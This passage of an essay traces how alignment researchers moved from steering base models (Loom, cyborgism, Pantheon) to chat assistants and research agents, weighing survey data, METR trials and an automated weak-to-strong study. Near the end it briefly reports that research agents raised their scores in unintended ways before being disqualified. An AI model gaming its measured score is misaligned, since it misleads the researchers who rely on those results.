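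Another reader compared the limit to a cake's baking time, which stays the same even if a hundred people help make the cake. This reader agreed that agents working alone would eventually overtake people who steer models, but replied that it wasn't settled how far steering could go, so people should build the tools that keep them involved for as long as possible. According to a different comment, the limit also applies to damage, because a badly aligned combination of person and model can't advance suddenly either.

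Kees and janus partly granted the point in the post and hoped for new kinds of thinking instead. Amdahl's law doesn't apply to those, because it compares the time needed for the same work with and without help. But someone still has to show that these new kinds of thinking exist. The best candidate in janus's account is the simulator idea, and it is hard to estimate anything from a single idea.

The law's limit comes from having a person in the process, so it applies equally to someone steering a base model in Loom and someone questioning ChatGPT. The claim that the law favours agents over simulators confuses whether a person is involved with what kind of model is used.

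When people delegate research to models, the time they need to review the results still limits how fast it goes. Suppose models produce reports instantly, and reviewing each one takes a fifth of the time a person would have needed to produce it. Research then goes five times as fast. If only one report in four is worth using, and the reviewer must read all four to find it, she spends four fifths of the original time and the speed-up falls to 1.25 times. If a model's criticisms let her review twice as fast, the speed-up rises to 2.5 times. OpenAI's work on assisted evaluation therefore mattered for speed as well as safety.

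For research to go a hundred times as fast, people could spend at most 1 percent of the original time on it, including review. They would have to leave most of the checking to other models or accept most of the results unchecked.

### Keeping a person in the lead

In *LLMs for Alignment Research*, Demski (2024) accepted tuned models but objected to making autonomy the goal. He had tried to use models for his own mathematical and philosophical research, mostly versions of Anthropic's assistant Claude from before Claude 3. He found GPT-4 worse for his purposes.

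The models helped him to program. A model might write bad code, but he could keep pointing out the faults until the code worked, and in an unfamiliar language this was sometimes faster than writing it himself. But when he tried to discuss technical safety work, he wrote, "I just get garbage." The models agreed enthusiastically with whatever he said and summarised his points back to him. Their structured arguments were usually wrong.

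He found the difference puzzling, because both activities involve turning an informal description into a formal one. People he asked suggested that there was less training text for mathematical philosophy, or that it was harder. In a footnote, he considered whether he was a worse programmer than safety researcher, since models help beginners more than experts. Ease of checking may also have contributed, because a failing program usually produces an error message that he could paste back into the conversation, while a bad definition of "agent" does not.

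Demski had no systematic experiments, and the models he complained about are now several generations old. But his argument doesn't depend on models staying that bad. If models help people who write code much more than people who work on alignment, they speed up capabilities research more than safety research. He concluded that making models comparatively more useful for safety should be a safety priority. Kees and janus had responded to the shortcomings of tuned models by going back to base models, whereas Demski wanted different tuning.

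Demski disliked how readily the existing assistants started on a task, and compared them to a nervous intern in the first week of a job who runs off to write a report at the slightest prompting. His brother once began a conversation with Bing's assistant by writing that he was thinking of making a role-playing game, and the assistant replied with sensible general advice. But his brother already had a specific game in mind and hadn't finished describing it, so it would have been more useful for the assistant to ask what kind of game he wanted.

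He thought companies drifted towards autonomy for reasons that had little to do with what users need. A model that makes whole pictures can learn from finished pictures, while one that helps a person revise a picture may need data that is harder to get. A button that does the whole job is also easier to imagine than a good way for a person and a model to work together, and it appeals to the people who control budgets. His brother's boss was looking forward to pressing a button and getting the code, but his brother, who worked with the code every day, could see why that wouldn't be enough.

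Demski had a separate objection to OpenAI, which by then described its goal as building "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher". He thought a group whose main approach to alignment is to use AI to speed up alignment research can easily lose sight of what that research is supposed to consist of. He wanted engineers to work in pairs or larger teams with safety researchers who had their own approaches, and to build tools for them. The researchers would test the tools on problems they already cared about and notice if the tools didn't help.

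His proposals for better training began with a familiar fault: when he asked for papers on a very specialised subject, the models usually invented them. The inventions were so plausible that he had to search for each one. He regarded this as fairly good performance by a system that predicts what people might write. The system lacked information, and users had no good way to supply it. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a list of ten references carries at most one bit of information, while marking each reference as real or invented carries up to ten and shows where the mistakes are.

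In the tool he imagined, a user highlights a faulty passage and either picks one of several suggested corrections or types another. The tool then proposes changes, meant to prevent the same fault in future, to the written principles that guide the model. Before accepting a change, the user sees examples of how the model would behave under it and can revise it if the side effects are bad.

He included that last step because Claude kept bringing up Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model against written principles, as the answer to whatever alignment problem he raised. He believed Anthropic had meant only to teach Claude some facts about itself and had made it enthusiastic about the method by accident. One reader thought the training method would teach that enthusiasm directly. Either way, a small amount of training had affected conversations on many subjects, so a researcher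 correcting a model could easily change more than she intended.

Money was another obstacle. Demski thought small groups could afford to tune models with about 8 billion parameters but, as far as he knew, not yet those above about 40 billion, the size at which he believed models applied new information sensibly across subjects. His plan therefore needed the cooperation of the companies whose priorities he was criticising.

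Readers also doubted that Demski's proposal differed much from existing work. One said that people building research assistants expected to describe an experiment in ordinary language and have a model help implement it quickly, not to leave the model working unsupervised. Demski agreed that nobody planned to do that, but still thought automation was the wrong stated goal. Another reader worried that a good collaborator would help everyone equally, and that more people work on capabilities than on safety. Demski shared this worry, so he wanted safety researchers to provide the feedback and the project to keep checking that it was improving safety work in particular.

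The comments also contain a little evidence about how people used these models. One reader had never had a useful long conversation with a tuned model, but got good results through a form of curation, asking a single question, rephrasing it and regenerating the answer several times. Another asked whether anyone had tried giving a base model an alignment paper to continue. The reply described a similar attempt, writing the beginning of a paper and letting a model finish it, which hadn't produced anything interesting.

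### Why Pantheon mostly used chat models

Kees had more reason than most people to make base models work, because he and Sofia Vanhanen built Pantheon as part of the cyborgism project. But *Pantheon Interface* reports that base models ended up with a much smaller role than the two had intended.

In Pantheon, a person types out a train of thought in short entries. Characters, which Kees and Vanhanen call daemons, respond with questions and comments, so that the model prompts the person. The daemons see only what the user has written, and their comments don't become part of the text, so the train of thought remains the user's own. In Loom, the model usually writes most of the words.

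The daemons ran on a chat model, by default OpenAI's GPT-4o. Kees and Vanhanen had first spent a lot of time writing prompts to make a base model produce interesting characters. Some of these worked fairly well until the characters had to respond to a real user's text. Someone's hurried notes looked nothing like the carefully written prompt, and the characters always collapsed into "chaotic nonsense". It was also hard to think of a document in which a character would naturally comment on a user's notes.

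*Cyborgism* had counted this sensitivity as an advantage, which it is for someone who shapes every sentence with the model in mind. But it makes extra work for people who just want to think about a problem, and Kees and Vanhanen wanted to spare users that work. They kept an unnamed base model only to guess the user's next thought. They sometimes found the guesses interesting, but thought this was far from the best use of a base model.

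The chat models had a different weakness in that daemons tended to get stuck on the same canned responses. Kees and Vanhanen put this down to mode collapse, a loss of variety that makes repeated outputs much alike. A model they tried using to choose which daemon should speak similarly kept favouring the same few, so the program picked daemons at random instead.

To avoid repetition, the default prompts made each daemon favour surprising comments when it narrowed down its list of candidates. One user looked through the discarded comments and found many that were better than the one the daemon had chosen. He was brainstorming, so an obvious follow-up question would have helped him more than a surprising one. Kees and Vanhanen had noticed the same problem and called their filter crude. They had also experimented a little with daemons that combined a base model, to add variety, with a chat model,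 to keep the comment relevant.

Pantheon's creators didn't measure whether it improved anyone's research. They built it without a particular use in mind and used it themselves for things like journals, work logs and thinking through personal problems. Pantheon is better evidence about how convenient base models are than about the quality of their ideas.

### Wentworth's objection to tools of any kind

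John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who works mainly on theory, argued in March 2023 that most people building AI tools for alignment were working on the wrong problem. The hard part of his research was finding the right operationalisation, meaning a mathematical definition or measurement that captures an informal idea. He already had enough random ideas, so a program for generating them was no use to him. He was willing to try a coding assistant, but programming an experiment took him hours or days, while working out which experiment would be useful took weeks or months.

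By Amdahl's law, a tool that makes programming instantaneous speeds up a project by 10 percent if the thinking takes four weeks and the programming two days.

But quick experiments may change how researchers think through a problem. A researcher who can have an experiment by the afternoon might run six to find out which was worth running, instead of reasoning about it for a month. This works well for testing when models agree with false statements, but poorly for defining what it means for a future system to be deceptive, which is closer to the problems Wentworth had in mind.

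A theorem prover also helped him less than one might expect, because it could show that a definition didn't let him prove what he wanted, but not how close he was. He predicted that if someone tuned a model on examples of good operationalisations, the examples would be poor, because whoever collected them wouldn't know what a good one looks like. He compared such tool-builders to a start-up that sells laboratory tools to biologists when none of its founders has worked in a laboratory. He guessed that this lack of experience would cut the chance of a really useful product by a factor of ten, even if the founders studied their users carefully.

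He advised doing alignment research for a while before building tools for it. His first attempt at a tool would have helped researchers write down things that experts keep track of in their heads, such as a concrete example to go with each step of a proof. He thought tools might double the pace of research on the hard problems, or at best increase it five to ten times. Gains at the top of that range would require understanding what makes exceptional researchers good, which he expected to be about as hard as training more of them.

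Some tool-builders mostly agreed. One had taken six months off from building tools to learn alignment research, and planned to alternate between the two while aiming for at least a tenfold improvement. Another reader thought inexperience would reduce the chance of success by 30 to 80 percent, less than Wentworth's 90, but doubted that any single product had ever tripled a researcher's output. This reader suggested that anyone who believes a tool has done so should ask whether they would rather work three hours a day with it or nine without it.

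The sharpest disagreement was over whether random ideas are useful. One reader argued that people tend to keep thinking along the same lines, and that a stream of loosely related text like Loom's can help them change direction, but warned that it might also lead them to ideas that merely sound right. Wentworth replied elsewhere in the discussion that almost every randomly generated idea will break some known constraint on a solution.

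The strength of that reply depends on how random the ideas are. If a solution has to meet ten independent constraints and each idea has a 50 percent chance of meeting each one, about one idea in a thousand will meet all ten. If a better model raises that chance to 80 percent, about one idea in nine will meet all ten. A person could read nine ideas in a few minutes, so this part of Wentworth's objection weakens as models improve.

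The need for expertise is harder to get around. Somebody still has to recognise the one good idea among the nine, and Wentworth estimated that at most a few dozen people had more than a couple of years' experience on the central problems. That shortage affects delegation as much as tools, because a reviewer who can't tell a robust definition from an ad hoc one can't judge the definitions an agent proposes either.

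## Why assistants and agents became the usual tools

In March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out, a team from AI Safety Camp, a programme for small-team safety research, asked alignment researchers how they worked and what software might help them. Only twenty-two people replied, and not all answered every question. The respondents were self-selected, but their answers predate the tools that later became standard, which makes them a good starting point for testing five explanations of the shift to assistants and agents: the effort it takes to use base models, access to those models, the abilities that later training added, a move in alignment research towards code and experiments, and the commercial incentives of model developers.

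### What researchers used and wanted in 2022

For notes and drafts, 11 people mentioned Google Docs, six mentioned pen and paper, and five mentioned Roam, a program for linking notes. Nobody mentioned a language model, though the question was about organising notes, which made that answer less likely. People who worked on concepts mostly read, wrote, talked and thought, and one spent 60 percent of the time thinking alone. Those who programmed experiments or studied the inner workings of models spent far more time coding and debugging than doing anything else, and one estimated it at 70 to 75 percent.

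Respondents complained of too much to read, slow writing and coding, and trouble finding ideas or turning them into experiments. One respondent, however, had produced so many ideas that it was hard to find the relevant ones and, like Wentworth, had little use for a machine that generates more of them.

The team then described several possible tools and asked people to assume that each one worked. Many strongly agreed that a simulated version of their favourite alignment researcher, commenting on their drafts, would make them more productive. They also liked summaries. They were less interested in a copy of the Alignment Forum on which GPT wrote the posts and comments, which is close to what janus was already doing with a base model. People's own suggestions included a chatbot that could answer questions about a paper, a specialist mathematics tool that could explain itself, and more help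 with code. In a separate interview, one person wanted a program that would read about interfaces, run experiments and write a report, as a graduate student might.

Most of these wishes describe an assistant, and the last one describes an agent. A base model could have met some of them, since janus used one to imitate alignment researchers. But janus later listed similar jobs for a hypothetical assistant, including programming machine learning experiments, connecting hundreds of pages of drafts to earlier work and putting ideas into formal mathematics. janus still didn't think an assistant's character was the best or only way to get such help, and wanted something closer to an extra part of the brain.

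The answers suggest that researchers wanted this kind of help before companies were selling much of it. They are weaker evidence of which tool people would have chosen in practice, because someone who assumes that a tool works doesn't have to consider how long it takes to learn or how often it fails.

### The effort that base models demand

If effort was the main reason assistants became the usual tools, most researchers would prefer an assistant even to an equally capable base model that was free. The exceptions would be people who had already practised steering base models a lot, like janus.

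The survey team often heard people dismiss GPT-3, usually after very little use or with poor prompts. The team's own sessions had been fruitful, so they suspected that most alignment researchers underrated it. *The Compleat Cybornaut*, a 2023 guide that Kees wrote with two other users of base models, describes these models as hard to control, with users spending hours coaxing useful work out of one. The three writers hoped to save others that time with a library of ready-made prompts. They also warned that the less someone knows about a subject, the harder it is to write a good opening, spot invented facts and decide what to ask next.

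Reading the continuations also takes time. A Loom session with 100 choices among eight continuations of 100 tokens each produces 80,000 tokens, or about 60,000 words. Someone who reads all of it at 250 words a minute needs four hours and ends up with a document of about 7,500 words. An experienced user rejects most continuations after a line or two, but a beginner doesn't yet know what to look for.

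Better base models reduced only part of this work. In 2023 janus got access to the base version of GPT-4 and described it in an answer to the forum question *Impressions from base GPT-4*. janus generated four continuations at a time, and often all four were technically correct and insightful. GPT-3 had sometimes needed far more continuations to produce a good one. janus called the new model "definitely useful for pre-paradigmatic alignment research", meaning research done before a field has settled its basic concepts. janus also thought that having the model in 2020 would have made a large difference.

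But the model was also harder to steer. It reacted strongly to small flaws in the opening, and sometimes generated complaints about incoherent text and then ended the document. Some outcomes that seemed possible never appeared, no matter which outputs janus selected, because the model stuck to its interpretation of the prompt. Gwern suggested that a model trained on more and better text infers more from each detail, including details the writer didn't intend. If so, people using better base models have somewhat less to read but need to write more carefully.

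Pantheon is the best evidence for this explanation. Kees and Vanhanen had a base model and the skill and motive to use it, but they still relied on a chat model for most of the work because the base model did poorly with ordinary users' notes.

Effort can't fully explain this, though, because alignment researchers learn difficult tools all the time. Several respondents in 2022 were already struggling with training runs spread over multiple processors. Researchers put in that effort when they expect it to help their work enough, but in 2023 even cyborgism's supporters promised little benefit for technical work. *The Compleat Cybornaut* lists technical alignment research among the subjects where a model's drift does the most harm. It describes models as roughly able to produce literature reviews and write-ups, but not sound new theories or experiments. ChatGPT became useful to people much sooner.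 For example, one user had made a simple web page with it while knowing almost no JavaScript.

### Access to base models

Researchers may also have been willing to use base models, but unable to because companies withdrew them. If so, we would expect them to have stopped when they lost access and started again when they regained it. OpenAI has a long record of withdrawing models. The dates in the first three rows of this table come from *Deprecations*, OpenAI's public list of models it is shutting down.

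| Base model | OpenAI's notice | Planned shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| code-davinci-002 | 20 March 2023 | 23 March 2023, later 4 January 2024 |
| The original GPT-3 models (ada, babbage, curie and davinci) | 6 July 2023 | 4 January 2024 |
| davinci-002 and babbage-002, their replacements | 26 September 2025 | 28 September 2026 |
| GPT-4 base | Never on general sale | Selected researchers only |

OpenAI gave users of code-davinci-002, the base model of the GPT-3.5 generation, three days' notice of the first withdrawal, but some of them kept access. An AI Safety Camp team working on cyborgism was still using the model in mid-April, and OpenAI's *Outage on code-davinci-002* (2023) records a fifteen-minute fault on 2 June. OpenAI then listed the model for shutdown a second time. Microsoft's *Azure OpenAI Service deprecated models* lists 14 June 2024 as the deadline for customers who already ran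 it on Microsoft's cloud service.

davinci-002 lasted longer. OpenAI stopped accepting new fine-tuning jobs for it in October 2024, which meant that users could no longer train their own versions. A year later OpenAI put it in a group of older models "with declining usage" and recommended two tuned models in its place. On a later version of the list, OpenAI no longer includes davinci-002 among the models awaiting shutdown, which suggests that the company switched it off as planned.

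Use may have declined because customers no longer wanted base models, or because they no longer wanted an old model. Davinci-002 had been on sale since 2023, while OpenAI had repeatedly replaced its tuned models. The company's usage figures can't separate these explanations because it never sold a newer base model alongside davinci-002.

OpenAI offered GPT-4 base to a small group of researchers studying alignment or the risks and effects of AI. These were the people most likely to use it as Kees and janus proposed, but selective access kept the method from spreading because newcomers couldn't casually try the model. In 2023 janus was also waiting for OpenAI's permission to publish any of the model's output, so others couldn't see for themselves what the method produced.

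Money was a smaller obstacle. OpenAI charged $20 per million tokens for the original davinci. A Loom session with 100 choices among eight 100-token continuations, and an average of 1,500 tokens of preceding text, would use about 230,000 tokens and cost $4.60 if the program sent the preceding text once for each set of eight. Sending it separately for each continuation would raise the cost to about $26, which is still small compared with a researcher's pay for the four hours of reading.

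Open-weight base models are the strongest evidence against this explanation. Anyone can download the weights and keep them, whatever the developer later decides. In 2023, *The Compleat Cybornaut* gave BLOOM and GPT-J as examples and predicted a steady supply of others. In 2024, Gwern pointed to Llama 3 405B, a far larger open model that researchers could also fine-tune. One reader replied that full fine-tuning would take about 100 Nvidia H100s. But running a model takes much less memory than training it. At two bytes per parameter, the weights take up 810 gigabytes and fit on eleven 80-gigabyte H100s. A research group can rent those by the hour.

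Lost access was probably not the main obstacle to using base models for alignment research. If it had been, researchers should have returned to them in 2024, but the cyborgism project's main new tool that year, Pantheon, ran mostly on GPT-4o, a chat model.

A narrower version of the explanation is more convincing. Researchers could always get a base model, but few could get one that matched the best tuned models of the day. Anyone else who wanted a fair comparison of the two ways of working had to use an older base model or one from another developer, which gave the assistant an advantage unrelated to tuning.

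Supporters of base models also limited access to their own tools. Conjecture owned Bonsai, the successor to Loom. The team behind the 2022 survey planned to keep most of its project private because capabilities researchers could have used the same tools. Kees and janus had considered making their tools awkward for newcomers for the same reason. Meanwhile, OpenAI let anyone with a web browser try ChatGPT. Secrecy may have been sensible given their fears, but it made their method less likely to become standard practice.

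### What later training added

A third explanation is that tuned models became more capable than any base model. If so, researchers should have switched tools after particular improvements in training, starting with the tasks where those improvements helped most.

*Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024), an annual survey of the field, describes large gains in a year when developers were not training much larger base models. On GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, models went from chance to the level of people with doctorates "just with post-training", the training that follows next-token prediction. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, OpenAI's o3 raised the best score from 2 to 25 percent. Models have since far exceeded those scores. The review dates the arrival of reasoning models to September 2024 and of agents to October. The abilities that agents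 depend on came mainly from post-training, and agents came into wide use over the following two years.

Reliability matters much more to an agent than to someone choosing among continuations in Loom, who can discard the bad ones. Suppose a project takes 200 steps and a single uncorrected mistake ruins it. An agent that gets each step right 99 percent of the time finishes about 13 percent of such projects. At 99.9 percent, it finishes about 82 percent. Someone comparing single answers from the two models would barely notice the difference. Tuning for reliability therefore helps most when nobody checks each step.

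The tasks also suited these tools. Agents became useful for code, where a program can check the result, before they became useful for arguments. Demski had earlier found that assistants, too, were more useful for code than for arguments.

Greater capability is a good explanation for the rise of agents but a weak one for the earlier change from base models to chat assistants. InstructGPT needed so little extra training that tuning probably just gave users easier access to abilities GPT-3 already had. And janus found the base GPT-4 far more intelligent than code-davinci-002, which shows how much of the progress between those generations came from training on text alone. Chat assistants became popular when their advantage over base models was mostly convenience.

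The scores also overstate the gap if testers gave the base model a bare question. In a fair test, someone skilled at prompting base models would write the prompt and choose among the answers. Few benchmark results come from tests like this.

### More code and more experiments

Alignment research also changed. If more researchers spend their days programming, more of them will use tools that help programmers, and theorists will adopt them later or not at all.

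*MATS Summer 2023 Retrospective* (Rocket, Gil and colleagues, 2023) reports that about a third of that summer's projects at MATS, a programme that pairs new researchers with experienced mentors, involved tests or demonstrations of what models do, and another fifth studied models' inner workings. Both kinds of project usually involve a lot of programming. *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment & safety* (Gavin, 2023) estimates that roughly 63 people worked full time on testing models and perhaps 80 on interpretability, the study of what a trained model computes. The 2024 edition gives more than 100 for each. These figures are rough guesses, and the categories changed between editions, but the figures suggest that work requiring code grew.

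Amdahl's law shows how much a coding tool helps each kind of researcher. If a tool doubles programming speed, someone who spends 70 to 75 percent of their time on code finishes a project 1.5 to 1.6 times as fast. For someone who spends 5 percent of their time on code, the gain is under 3 percent. Researchers could therefore reasonably disagree about whether the same assistant is indispensable or pointless. Those who test models have another reason to use tuned ones, since the systems that people worry about are usually the ones companies have released to the public.

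But programming doesn't automatically favour tuned models. In 2022 the best-known coding tool was GitHub Copilot, which some survey respondents had in mind when they asked for help with code. It ran on Codex, a model OpenAI had trained to predict code as GPT-3 predicts text. Copilot suggested a continuation, and the programmer accepted, edited or ignored it. Many programmers therefore worked much as janus did, choosing at every step what to keep from a text predictor. They later moved to assistants that could take instructions, and then to agents that could run the tests themselves, so something besides the amount of code must explain the change.

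It's also hard to tell whether the tools or the shift toward experiments came first. A tool that makes experiments easier encourages people to run more of them, and some theorists may have turned to experiments because assistants made programming easier. Agents can't have caused the pattern at MATS in 2023 because they were not yet good enough to matter, but they may well have strengthened it since. Testing also grew for a separate and obvious reason, which is that by 2023 there were powerful models in public use to test.

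### What companies could sell

Alignment researchers are a tiny part of the market for language models. If 300 of them each ran one $4.60 Loom session every working day, together they would spend about $345,000 a year, hardly enough to pay for a specialised product. A company has far more reason to improve the models that programmers and office workers pay for. If this explanation is right, we would expect researchers to end up with tools made for those customers.

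OpenAI's notices mostly fit this prediction. Customers could replace the original GPT-3 models with newer base models, but the company recommended only tuned models as replacements for code-davinci-002, davinci-002 and babbage-002. In 2026 it also began to close its fine-tuning service. It stopped accepting new organisations in May and plans to refuse all new training jobs from 6 January 2027. This is a setback for Demski's plan as well as for cyborgism, since he wanted safety researchers to tune models for their own work. Gwern had argued in 2024 that the service was already unfit for research because it made only shallow changes to the model and hid the details.

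Commercial incentives also gave assistants an advantage unrelated to research. Companies paid for good interfaces, support and frequent improvements, while users of base models relied on tools that a few enthusiasts maintained in their spare time. If companies had spent as much on branching interfaces, Loom might have become much easier to use, though nobody can say whether it would have become popular.

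Still, many researchers had asked for something similar to assistants in their 2022 answers, which is evidence against the view that the market imposed assistants on them against their will. Companies with ordinary commercial motives also gave away base models. Commercial incentives explain what companies built better than what researchers chose, and much of their effect on researchers came through access and capability. OpenAI, for example, had little commercial reason to keep selling a base model and a strong one to train better agents.

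Of the five explanations, effort best accounts for the move to chat, and later training for the move to agents. Access mattered mostly at the frontier. The growth of coding made both changes more valuable to more people, and commercial incentives kept them going. This ranking is a judgement from scattered evidence, because nobody asked a good sample of alignment researchers why they changed tools when they did.

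### What became of cyborgism

Cyborgism had some institutional support in its first year. Teams at AI Safety Camp and MATS worked on it in 2023. SERI MATS (2023), as MATS was then called, announced that janus and Kees would mentor in its summer programme, and they were two of its 15 mentors. One of the nine workshops held for the 60 participants that summer was on exploring base models with Loom.

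Later that year, Gavin's review of the field listed cyborgism as an example in a category called "Make AI solve it". Kees and janus would probably have objected to the label, since they had proposed cyborgism so that AI would not have to solve the problem by itself. The other example was scalable oversight, a set of methods for supervising models on work that people can't easily judge. Gavin thought the large laboratories were relying almost entirely on it.

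Some of the tools survived. The best-documented is a Loom plugin for Obsidian, a note-taking program that three people had mentioned in the 2022 survey. When the plugin was a little over two years old, Obsidian Stats listed 5,970 downloads and 26 code changes in the previous year, the latest more than five months earlier. Those numbers are respectable for a volunteer project but very small for a tool meant to change how a field works. Many of the downloads probably came from writers and hobbyists with no connection to alignment.

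Three years after the original post, the LessWrong tag page for *Cyborgism* was still a stub. That post was still the most popular of the 15 listed there as most relevant. Four of the 15 were from the preceding year, none by Kees or janus. One is about personal agents, another is about a tool for following conversations, and a third is about progress in whole brain emulation. The word now covers human enhancement in general, of which base models are only a small part.

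janus moved in another direction. By 2025 janus was contributing to research on the characters that tuned models take on, a subject that researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic were studying too. Years of watching characters emerge from base models are good preparation for this. janus had claimed from the beginning that the method's main benefit was a better understanding of models, and that claim has lasted better than the hope of faster research. But the person who knew base models best was now studying tuned ones.

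*The Compleat Cybornaut* anticipated that companies might release fewer of their best models in base form, and described cyborgism as a practice or attitude that could outlive any particular kind of model. By that definition, a researcher who asks Claude for six hypotheses, rejects five and rewrites the sixth is still practising a little cyborgism.

### Whether measured benefit drove adoption

All five explanations could be true even if assistants did not make researchers more productive. People might have adopted them because they felt helpful. The best evidence on whether such feelings are reliable comes from programmers.

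METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, published a randomised trial in July 2025. Sixteen experienced developers worked on 246 real tasks from open-source projects they had contributed to for years, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. When they could, most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in assistant, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The developers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24 percent, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20 percent, but tasks took 19 percent longer when they could use AI.

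For a task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI, the developers believed they had needed 80 minutes with it but actually needed about 119, so they overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. METR had chosen a difficult case for an assistant, since these developers knew their code extremely well and worked to high standards. The result shows that people can willingly use a tool and be sure that it saves time when it actually slows them down, but it does not show that AI slowed down other programmers.

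In August 2025, METR began repeating the experiment with newer tools, and it reported the results in February 2026. For developers who had taken part in the first trial, it estimated that AI cut the time needed by 18 percent, with a range from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. For newly recruited developers, it estimated a saving of 4 percent, with a range from 15 percent less to 9 percent more. Both ranges include no effect. METR thought these figures were unreliable and probably understated the time saved, because 30 to 50 percent of the developers said they had held back some tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. The trial can't measure how much AI helps with those tasks, which may be the ones where it helps most.

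That difficulty is also evidence about adoption. By late 2025, many developers avoided working without these tools even when METR paid them to, although the best available measurements still couldn't rule out that the tools made no difference.

Anthropic's survey of its own staff was much more favourable. In August 2025 the company asked 132 engineers and researchers about their use of Claude and interviewed 53 of them. On average, they used Claude in about 60 percent of their work and believed it made them 50 percent more productive, roughly two to three times the gain they reported for a year earlier. They also estimated that they wouldn't otherwise have done 27 percent of the work they did with Claude. But more than half said they could fully delegate at most a fifth of their work to Claude.

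Anthropic sells Claude, its staff know the product unusually well, and the gains are their own estimates. If they overestimated their speed by the same factor as the developers in METR's first trial, a reported gain of 50 percent would become a gain of about 1 percent. There's no particular reason to expect the same error from different people with better tools, but the example shows that a self-reported gain of this size is weak evidence of a real one. The extra 27 percent is also hard to value, because it may include both experiments that nobody had time for and work that wasn't worth doing.

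Both the trials and the staff survey mainly concern coding, so they are most relevant to researchers who build tests and run experiments, and have little bearing on someone trying to define deception. Even in experimental work, finishing a programming task sooner isn't the same as learning something true about a model. Later evidence on research agents addresses that kind of learning more directly.

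The order of events also suggests that measured benefit did not cause the adoption. Chat assistants were already common in 2023 and 2024, before METR had any results, and its first result was negative. Users adopted the tools based on their own impressions, as janus had adopted GPT-3. These users may have noticed real gains that the trials missed, especially in unfamiliar programming languages or with the newer agents.

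Nobody appears to have published a head-to-head trial of Loom and an assistant on alignment research, and one would be difficult to run. A trial with two separate groups would need about 64 people in each, or 128 in total, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation in the quality of their work. That is nearly six times as many people as answered the 2022 survey. If everyone used both tools on different problems, about 34 people might be enough, assuming each person's results with the two tools correlate at 0.5. Either design would need experts who could judge the results without knowing which tool had produced them. Participants would also need several weeks of practice with Loom beforehand, because a trial with beginners would mostly measure how hard Loom is to learn.

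## What research agents have produced so far

METR's trials measured how quickly programmers finished tasks. Three studies from 2026 instead gave agents a whole research problem and judged the results. In two of them, both done through Anthropic's fellowship programme, the agents worked towards a numerical score and beat the human researchers they were compared with. In the third, run mainly from Princeton University, the agents had to answer open questions, and the researchers who had set them rejected both of the agents' papers.

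### Training a strong model on a weak model's labels

If an AI system becomes better than people at some task, people may have to train it with judgements worse than its own. Researchers can't test this directly without such a system, so they use a stand-in called weak-to-strong supervision. A small model takes the place of the people and labels a set of examples, some of them incorrectly. Researchers then train a larger model on those labels. If the larger model just copies them, it does no better than the small one. But it often has information about the task that the small model lacks, and a good training method gets it to use that information.

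In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave this problem to a team of agents. The main task was to predict which of two chat replies people prefer. The teacher was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, a tuned model with about half a billion parameters, and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base, a base model with about 4 billion.

Their measure of success was the "performance gap recovered", or PGR. It compares the student with its teacher and with the accuracy the student would reach if it trained on correct labels:

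PGR = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (accuracy with correct labels − teacher's accuracy)

Suppose the teacher is right 60 percent of the time and the student would reach 80 percent with correct labels. A student that reaches 75 percent using only the teacher's labels has a PGR of 0.75.

Two researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods, and the best of these reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the same problem. Each had its own workspace, where it could propose an idea, train the student and send predictions to a server that returned a PGR. The agents shared findings and code on a forum, and nobody prescribed a sequence of steps. After five days and 800 combined hours of work, which cost about $18,000, they had a method that reached a PGR of 0.97. With the accuracies in the example, the researchers' best method would bring the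 student to 64.6 percent and the agents' method to 79.4 percent.

The difference is big, but the comparison favoured the agents. The researchers were adjusting methods from earlier papers, while the agents were free to invent new ones. The agents also put in about seven times as many hours, if the two researchers worked eight-hour days. And they could submit as many sets of predictions as they liked, so they were using the test questions to guide their search. Agents also raised their scores in unintended ways that none of the authors had predicted, though Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, reports that the company detected and disqualified those entries.

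One of the methods, which scored 0.78, gives a sense of the agents' ideas.

1. Before any training, it asks the student which reply is better, wording the question in several ways and showing the replies in both orders. The student's probabilities for "A" and "B" give its opinion.
2. It estimates how often the teacher goes wrong on different kinds of example, such as those where the teacher is unsure or where the student's opinion changes with the wording.
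3. It combines the student's opinion and the teacher's label into a new probability that A is better.
4. It trains the student on these new labels, then repeats the estimate using the trained student's opinions.

Suppose the student gives reply A a 70 percent chance of being better, but the teacher chose B. If the teacher is right only 60 percent of the time on examples like this, the new label gives A a 61 percent chance, which reverses the teacher's choice. If the teacher is right 90 percent of the time, A's chance falls to 21 percent.

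A statistician would recognise every part of this. Wen and colleagues describe most of the agents' ideas as simple and intuitive and a few as "alien".

The method begins by prompting a base model, which would also look familiar to a Loom user. For one comparison, Wen and colleagues used a prompt carefully optimised for Anthropic's base models. So base models were still objects of research, although few alignment researchers now used them to help with their thinking.

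### How well the methods worked elsewhere

A training method for one small model on one dataset isn't very useful by itself, so Wen and colleagues tested two of the agents' ideas on two other tasks, checking solutions to mathematics problems and checking code. Under their rules, they could adjust settings but not change the methods.

| Task | Best method, PGR | Other method, PGR |
|---|---|---|
| Checking mathematics | 0.94 | 0.75 |
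| Checking code | 0.47 | Below zero |

Even 0.47 was about double what the researchers' own methods achieved on code. The other method left the student worse than its teacher. It relied heavily on the student's predictions from before training, which were much less accurate for code than for mathematics.

The team also tried one idea, the relabelling method that had scored 0.78, on Claude Sonnet 4, one of Anthropic's commercial models, using the company's normal training systems. The result improved by half a point, which was within the noise. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* describes the results as having vanished in production. That is a little strong for a single trial that didn't include the method that had scored 0.97. Wen and colleagues suspect that they got the student's opinions out of Sonnet 4 badly, since they tried only the simplest way of asking.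 They also concede that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular models and data they were working with, so a researcher would probably need to test such a method again on a new model.

### Nine agents with the same idea

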